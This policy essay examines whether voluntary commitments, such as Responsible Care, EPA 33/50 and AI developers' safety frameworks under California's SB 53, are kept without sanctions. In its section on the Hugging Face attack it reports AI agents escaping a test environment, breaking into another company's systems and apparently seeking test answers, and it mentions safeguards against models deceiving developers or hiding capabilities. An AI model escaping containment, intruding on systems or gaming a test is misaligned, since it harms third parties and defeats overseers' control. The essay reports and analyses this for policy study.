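According to Lenox, the American chemical industry's association started Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members had to adopt codes of good practice on matters such as pollution prevention, but in the early years no outsider checked that they had. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for its size and type.

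Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". In several versions of a later analysis of individual plants, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7% to 9% relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting it by about 6% a year.

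The industry replied that this was out of date. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the defence that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. With that reply, the industry conceded part of the criticism, since the original programme lacked outside checks. A fairer objection is that toxic releases are weak evidence about accidents, which Responsible Care was also meant to prevent.

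The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the other programme, called 33/50. In 1991 it asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals to 33% below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50% below by 1995. About 17% of eligible companies joined, but they accounted for 61% of the releases. By 1995 releases had fallen by 55%. More than a quarter of that fall had happened by 1991, so the programme can't have caused all of it.

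Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied 123 chemical companies and found that the programme reduced releases by about 28% between 1991 and 1993, compared with what they would otherwise have been. Companies that join a programme may be ones that would have cut pollution anyway, so Khanna and Damon corrected for this by first estimating which companies were likely to join. Companies joined partly to win public recognition and partly to avoid the cost of future regulation and liability. This is some of the best evidence that regulatory threats influence companies, although it is about joining a programme rather than keeping a promise once made.

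Later research has disputed the 28%. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) warn that companies may exaggerate in voluntary reports, so they used data from compulsory reporting by individual facilities. In 2007, they had argued that the fall in releases might be the continuation of an existing trend. However, Sam, Innes and Khanna found that joining the program encouraged companies to adopt environmental management systems, which then reduced their releases.

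A more important limitation here is that these studies could miss the effect of threatened regulation. A new pollution law would have applied to members and non-members alike, so both had some reason to fear it. If that fear made every company cleaner, comparing the two groups would not show it. The EPA also said that taking part in 33/50 was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that refused would face no extra scrutiny (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008). The studies therefore show what a voluntary programme adds when companies face no individual penalty for breaking its terms. Responsible Care apparently added nothing, and the effect of 33/50 is still in dispute.

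### Which AI promises meet the same conditions?

In these cases, companies did more of what they had promised, or of what a regulator wanted, when each company had its own target, outsiders could measure the result, and missing the deadline had consequences. The European car law met all three conditions. The carmakers' earlier agreement had a measurable result and a deadline, but no targets for individual companies. Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor a penalty. These few cases can't prove that the conditions cause better compliance, partly because the car law introduced individual targets and heavy fines at the same time.

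The table applies the conditions to some AI safety promises.

| Promise | Target for each company? | Can outsiders measure it? | Deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Yes | February 2025 |
| Publish a report on each significant new model (White House) | Yes | Mostly | None stated |
| Don't deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold (Seoul) | Yes, but the company sets it | Rarely | Applies to every model |
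| Protect model weights (White House) | No definite target | No | None |
| Prioritise research on societal risks (White House) | No definite target | No | None |
| Hire an outside auditor (2026 accord) | Yes | Yes | 31 December 2026 |

The Seoul promise to publish a framework looks best on paper, yet at least eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline. Like the carmakers' 2008 target, and unlike their 2015 one, it had a deadline but no consequences for missing it. Website operators kept the same kind of promise in the late 1990s, when a policy was easy to post and could contain very little.

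The promise not to deploy a dangerous model matters most for safety and is among the hardest to check. Each developer chooses the threshold for danger, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. SB 53 lacks the strengths of the car law because it does not require anyone other than the developer to set the threshold or measure the model against it, and its fine does not grow with the developer's revenue.

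## Breaches and revisions since the promises became law

There is little sign that companies have kept their promises more carefully since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and so little evidence that they learned from watching a legislature turn promises into law. By the end of February, critics had accused OpenAI and Google of departing from their frameworks, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. California seems to have fined nobody under SB 53, and when it sued OpenAI in November it cited older laws.

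### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. In the framework, OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place before releasing a model rated high. However, OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but was treating it as high anyway and "activating the associated safeguards".

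Some of these safeguards are meant to stop outsiders from using the model for hacking. Others guard against misalignment, in case the model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about when the framework required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project thought that a high cybersecurity rating was enough. OpenAI said the rating had to occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify what it meant in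 the system card.

OpenAI based its view of the model's autonomy on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was sure it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

Among the critics, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

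The Midas Project's fuller account, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that two independent commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording clear. It adds that OpenAI announced in the system card's introduction that it was activating the safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

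The complaint about timing is especially hard to answer because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. OpenAI could easily have added the condition about autonomy in January. It may have sincerely believed that the framework already included the condition. If it had doubts, the risk of a fine was evidently too small to make it edit the text.

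A court would first have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's reading was wrong but honest and reasonable, the good-faith exception could shield it from liability for its statements about compliance, but not for the missing safeguards. If the text was ambiguous, the state would have trouble proving any violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already noted that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. Until a court settles this, a vague framework gives its developer a legal advantage.

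### Google's Deep Think

Google faced a similar complaint a week later. On 12 February it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

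According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, the public used the model for seven days without a report on it.

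That inference is plausible but unproven. Google may have done all the testing it promised, but outsiders did not have the published results. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was also late. The delay was shorter this time, but two releases from one company are weak evidence of a law's effect.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex came with a card detailed enough for critics to find the disputed passage in it. SB 53 may have contributed to this difference, because it now requires a report with each new frontier model. However, OpenAI had already published system cards for most of its major models, and it presented GPT-4.1 as an exception.

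### What California has done about it

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta intended to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the new laws.

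By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public case seeking a fine under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else. The state may be investigating in private, and eleven months is not long to bring a case under a new statute. A careful prosecutor might also avoid starting with a dispute over ambiguous wording, because a loss would help every other developer with a vague framework.

But companies can judge the risk only by what they see, and they have seen a leading developer pay no fine for at least ten months after a watchdog publicly accused it of breaking its own framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choosing, follow it, and be honest about it.

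### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had switched off some of the filters used in its public products. AI agents running on these models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI learned what had happened only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

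OpenAI disclosed the attack itself, though it could hardly have kept it secret once the victim had reported it to the FBI. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web. None of these companies had clearly been under a duty to tell California. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face attack fits them badly:

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | Did the attack qualify? |
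|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to death or injury | No, there are no reports of anyone dying or being hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, the known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

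The last row depends on facts that outsiders don't have. An agent that escapes through a software flaw has not necessarily deceived anyone, and SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says only that it is unclear whether the attack met it.

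Senator Scott Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake and that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. Wiener has a good case. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Because the requirement depended on the model's behavior and the risk it created, a developer could not have waited to see whether anyone got hurt.

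The attack could still be evidence of a breach that SB 53 does cover. A developer must follow its framework whether or not a failure leads to a reportable incident. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. Critics had raised the same issue over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. If the Attorney General had brought a case then, a court might have begun before the July tests to settle what the framework required, though there is no evidence that this would have prevented the attack.

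### Older laws and a single defendant

Attorneys general responded quickly without using SB 53. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of documents and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop the tests in which it prompts models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it had them under control.

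The fifteen states did not include California, New York or Illinois, the three with laws on frontier AI. OpenAI was free to refuse the requests, since the letter was not a court order. But if the states enforced the last request, OpenAI would have to stop part of its research, which could easily cost it more than an SB 53 fine.

California opened its own investigation, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta already had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company had signed a binding agreement with state officials when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, one of which was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. Unlike SB 53, it binds only OpenAI. A state can therefore make one company's promises enforceable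 without legislating for the whole industry, at least when the company needs the state's approval for something.

At the end of September Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the case.

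The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with already public material. No court has ruled on these allegations.

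The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. It does not cite SB 53, although the allegation that the company ignored its own policies seems to fall under that law. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes.

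The older laws have practical advantages for the state. In this suit it seeks penalties, as it could under SB 53, and also a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct and remedy the danger. The deception claim resembles the one that Kelley Drye expected the Federal Trade Commission to bring over the White House pledges. A state brought the case instead, and only after an attack with an identifiable victim.

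The state's suit against OpenAI is much closer to a penalty for a broken promise than SB 53 is. If the state wins, only OpenAI will pay, and it will pay for what it said and did. The state sued about four months after the attack, far sooner than a new law could take effect. A company that expects such suits has a reason to keep its word regardless of how legislators treat its rivals.

The threat is much weaker for breaches that hurt nobody. The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex led to no public case, though critics thought the framework's wording was clear. The claim of deception also depends on OpenAI's reassuring statements, so a company that had promised nothing about its test environments would have been harder to accuse of misleading people about them.

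### Is the next law coming faster?

California has passed two AI laws since the attack, both signed by Newsom on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

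The attack on Hugging Face can at most have helped these laws through their last stages, although Newsom signed them within two months of it. Legislators were already promoting two bills on independent AI assessments in June, according to *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026), and these were evidently the bills he signed.

A bill introduced on 7 December is a much better candidate. Bauer-Kahan's AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, or AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, are sponsoring this bill too. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would make these changes:

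- Developers would have to report incidents like the summer's losses of control within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- They would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them.
- The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large frontier developers.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.
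- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

The bill would also define a large frontier developer by its spending on frontier AI research and development, with a threshold of $100 million a year. SB 53 uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue, so a well-funded company with few customers can avoid its main duties. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, likewise reports that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

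The link between a company's failure and the proposed law is clearer for this bill than it was for SB 53. Bauer-Kahan's office names the Hugging Face attack and explains which gap it exposed. The bill came less than five months after the attack. Its sponsors could also amend an existing statute, which is usually quicker than writing a new one. OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training.

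But the bill is not yet law, and companies have good reason to expect a milder final version, given what happened to earlier bills. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it. If the bill passes in 2027 without urgency provisions, it will take effect in January 2028, about eighteen months after the attack. That is longer than the time between the missed Seoul deadline in February 2025 and SB 53 taking effect.

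The failure behind the bill was also mainly a dangerous accident. Bauer-Kahan's office complains that the public knows about these incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them, and says accountability should not depend on that choice. It does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. Legislators would have had much the same reason to act if OpenAI had never promised to monitor its tests. The new duties would also apply to every large developer, including any that had kept its agents under control.

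Still, the attack suggests that one company can sometimes greatly change the chance that a law passes. A developer deciding how closely to monitor a dangerous test now has a recent example of how legislators may respond if it goes wrong. The threat of legislation is therefore more likely to affect precautions against spectacular accidents than promises about paperwork, although the company responsible for an accident will usually worry more about being sued than about a new law.

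### Why an enforceable promise may shrink

Once a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and has a one in ten chance each time of skipping a test it promised. If the state fined it the maximum of $1 million in half of those cases, it would pay an average of 4 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $200,000 a year. Deleting the promise would take a few hours of a lawyer's time and might bring some bad publicity.

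A $1 million fine is too small to stop a company from skipping a test if releasing its model a week early would earn it several million dollars. But the same fine may be large enough to make the company edit its safety document to promise less. A small fine can therefore weaken companies' promises without improving their conduct. A much larger fine would deter more breaches, but it would also give companies a stronger incentive to word their promises cautiously.

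Companies also have reasons not to cut promises from their frameworks. A detailed framework can reassure customers, employees and investors. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to address ten matters, so a company can't promise nothing. And a company that expects to keep a promise risks little by leaving it in.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company separating its legal duties from its voluntary promises. Before SB 53, its main safety document was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher describes as a set of conditional promises to add a particular safeguard or pause if a model reached a particular capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but it did not use this policy as the framework the law requires. It published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect.

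Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic therefore had an enforceable framework that left it more discretion, alongside its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which the state could not enforce as the company's framework. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law required.

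That is a reasonable purpose for a second document. A company may want to try ambitious safeguards that it isn't sure it can maintain, and it would be unwise to expose every experiment to a fine. If SB 53 had forced Anthropic to treat its whole policy as legally binding, the company might have removed the ambitious parts. But we would also expect a company that wanted to limit its liability to keep a second document, and the effect on the public is the same either way. An auditor in Illinois checking the compliance framework could give Anthropic a perfect result even if the company had abandoned much of its voluntary policy.

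The separation doesn't remove all legal risk. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, the state could try to fine it under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This was a revision, not a breach, because Anthropic changed the text openly. It is better evidence about deterrence than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. No statute required the pause, so a company that feared provoking legislators into requiring one would have had a reason to keep the promise. Anthropic dropped it even though California had shown five months earlier that it would turn some promises into law.

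The company's stated reasons were competition and the pressure on its own judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to slow down at great commercial cost while its rivals continued, so staff had a reason to want the tests to show the model was below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

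A strict promise can make a company less safe if it leads staff to misjudge how dangerous their models are. This risk is greatest where capabilities are hard to measure. OpenAI, for example, had no definitive way to test for long-range autonomy when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. Dropping the duty to pause removes the pressure on staff to misjudge, but it also removes the protection that the duty provides. Another remedy is to keep the duty and have outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

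Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This free-rider problem is an argument for a law that binds every developer. SB 53 does little to solve it because it never requires developers to pause. If legislators had required all large developers to stop under the same conditions, Anthropic could have kept its promise without falling behind its American rivals.

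Neither man blamed SB 53. The law could help explain why Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework, but it does not explain well why the company changed its voluntary policy, which it had already kept apart from that framework. The threat of further legislation may also have looked weak at the time. In December, President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, and on 20 March the White House recommended that Congress override them without requiring safety frameworks in their place.

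### Were frameworks stronger before the law?

Companies had been weakening their promises before any state could enforce them. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time "without clear justification". The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. SB 53 did not yet exist, so they based this prediction on commercial pressure.

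The frameworks also contained few strong promises to begin with. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measured risk against what their competitors were doing, which would let them all lower their standards together.

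These scores measure what the documents promise, not how well companies keep those promises. The criteria are also demanding for such a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But researchers could use the scores as a baseline and apply the same criteria to the frameworks that companies now use to comply with SB 53, to see whether companies promise less than before. A lower score for Anthropic's compliance framework would not be surprising, and changes at the companies that started near the bottom would be more interesting.

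SB 53 probably requires some of those companies to add material to their frameworks. The law makes developers describe their internal governance, for example, and in 2025 seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. A company covered by SB 53 can still describe weak arrangements, but it can't leave the subject out. The law may therefore improve the least detailed frameworks while giving the companies with the most detailed ones a reason to cut them back.

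Some frameworks have become more detailed. xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders. In the fuller version it published that August, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A single number like this makes a promise easy to check. Gallagher also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

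The threat of legislation may have encouraged xAI, since SB 53 was before the California legislature that summer, but xAI was also six months late with the document. A week after publishing its limit, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just below the limit. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model, but a similar release today could bring a fine. A company drafting a framework now therefore has a reason to avoid giving a number, or to state every exception in advance.

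More recently, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its agents escaped in the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web. If the new version has stricter testing rules, it will be evidence against the idea that companies promise less when their promises are legally binding. But OpenAI decided to rewrite the rules after a serious attack, with investigations under way, so the fines in SB 53 are unlikely to have been its main reason.

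California could limit the incentive to promise less by deciding what a framework must contain. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it implements SB 53. Gallagher would go further and have independent experts write the standards, as they do in accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors apply to companies.

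Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards by arguing that AI changes too quickly for them. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but that does not mean each company has to write its own. An independent board could revise a required test every few months without waiting for the legislature. A developer that dropped its voluntary promise to run that test would still have to run it.
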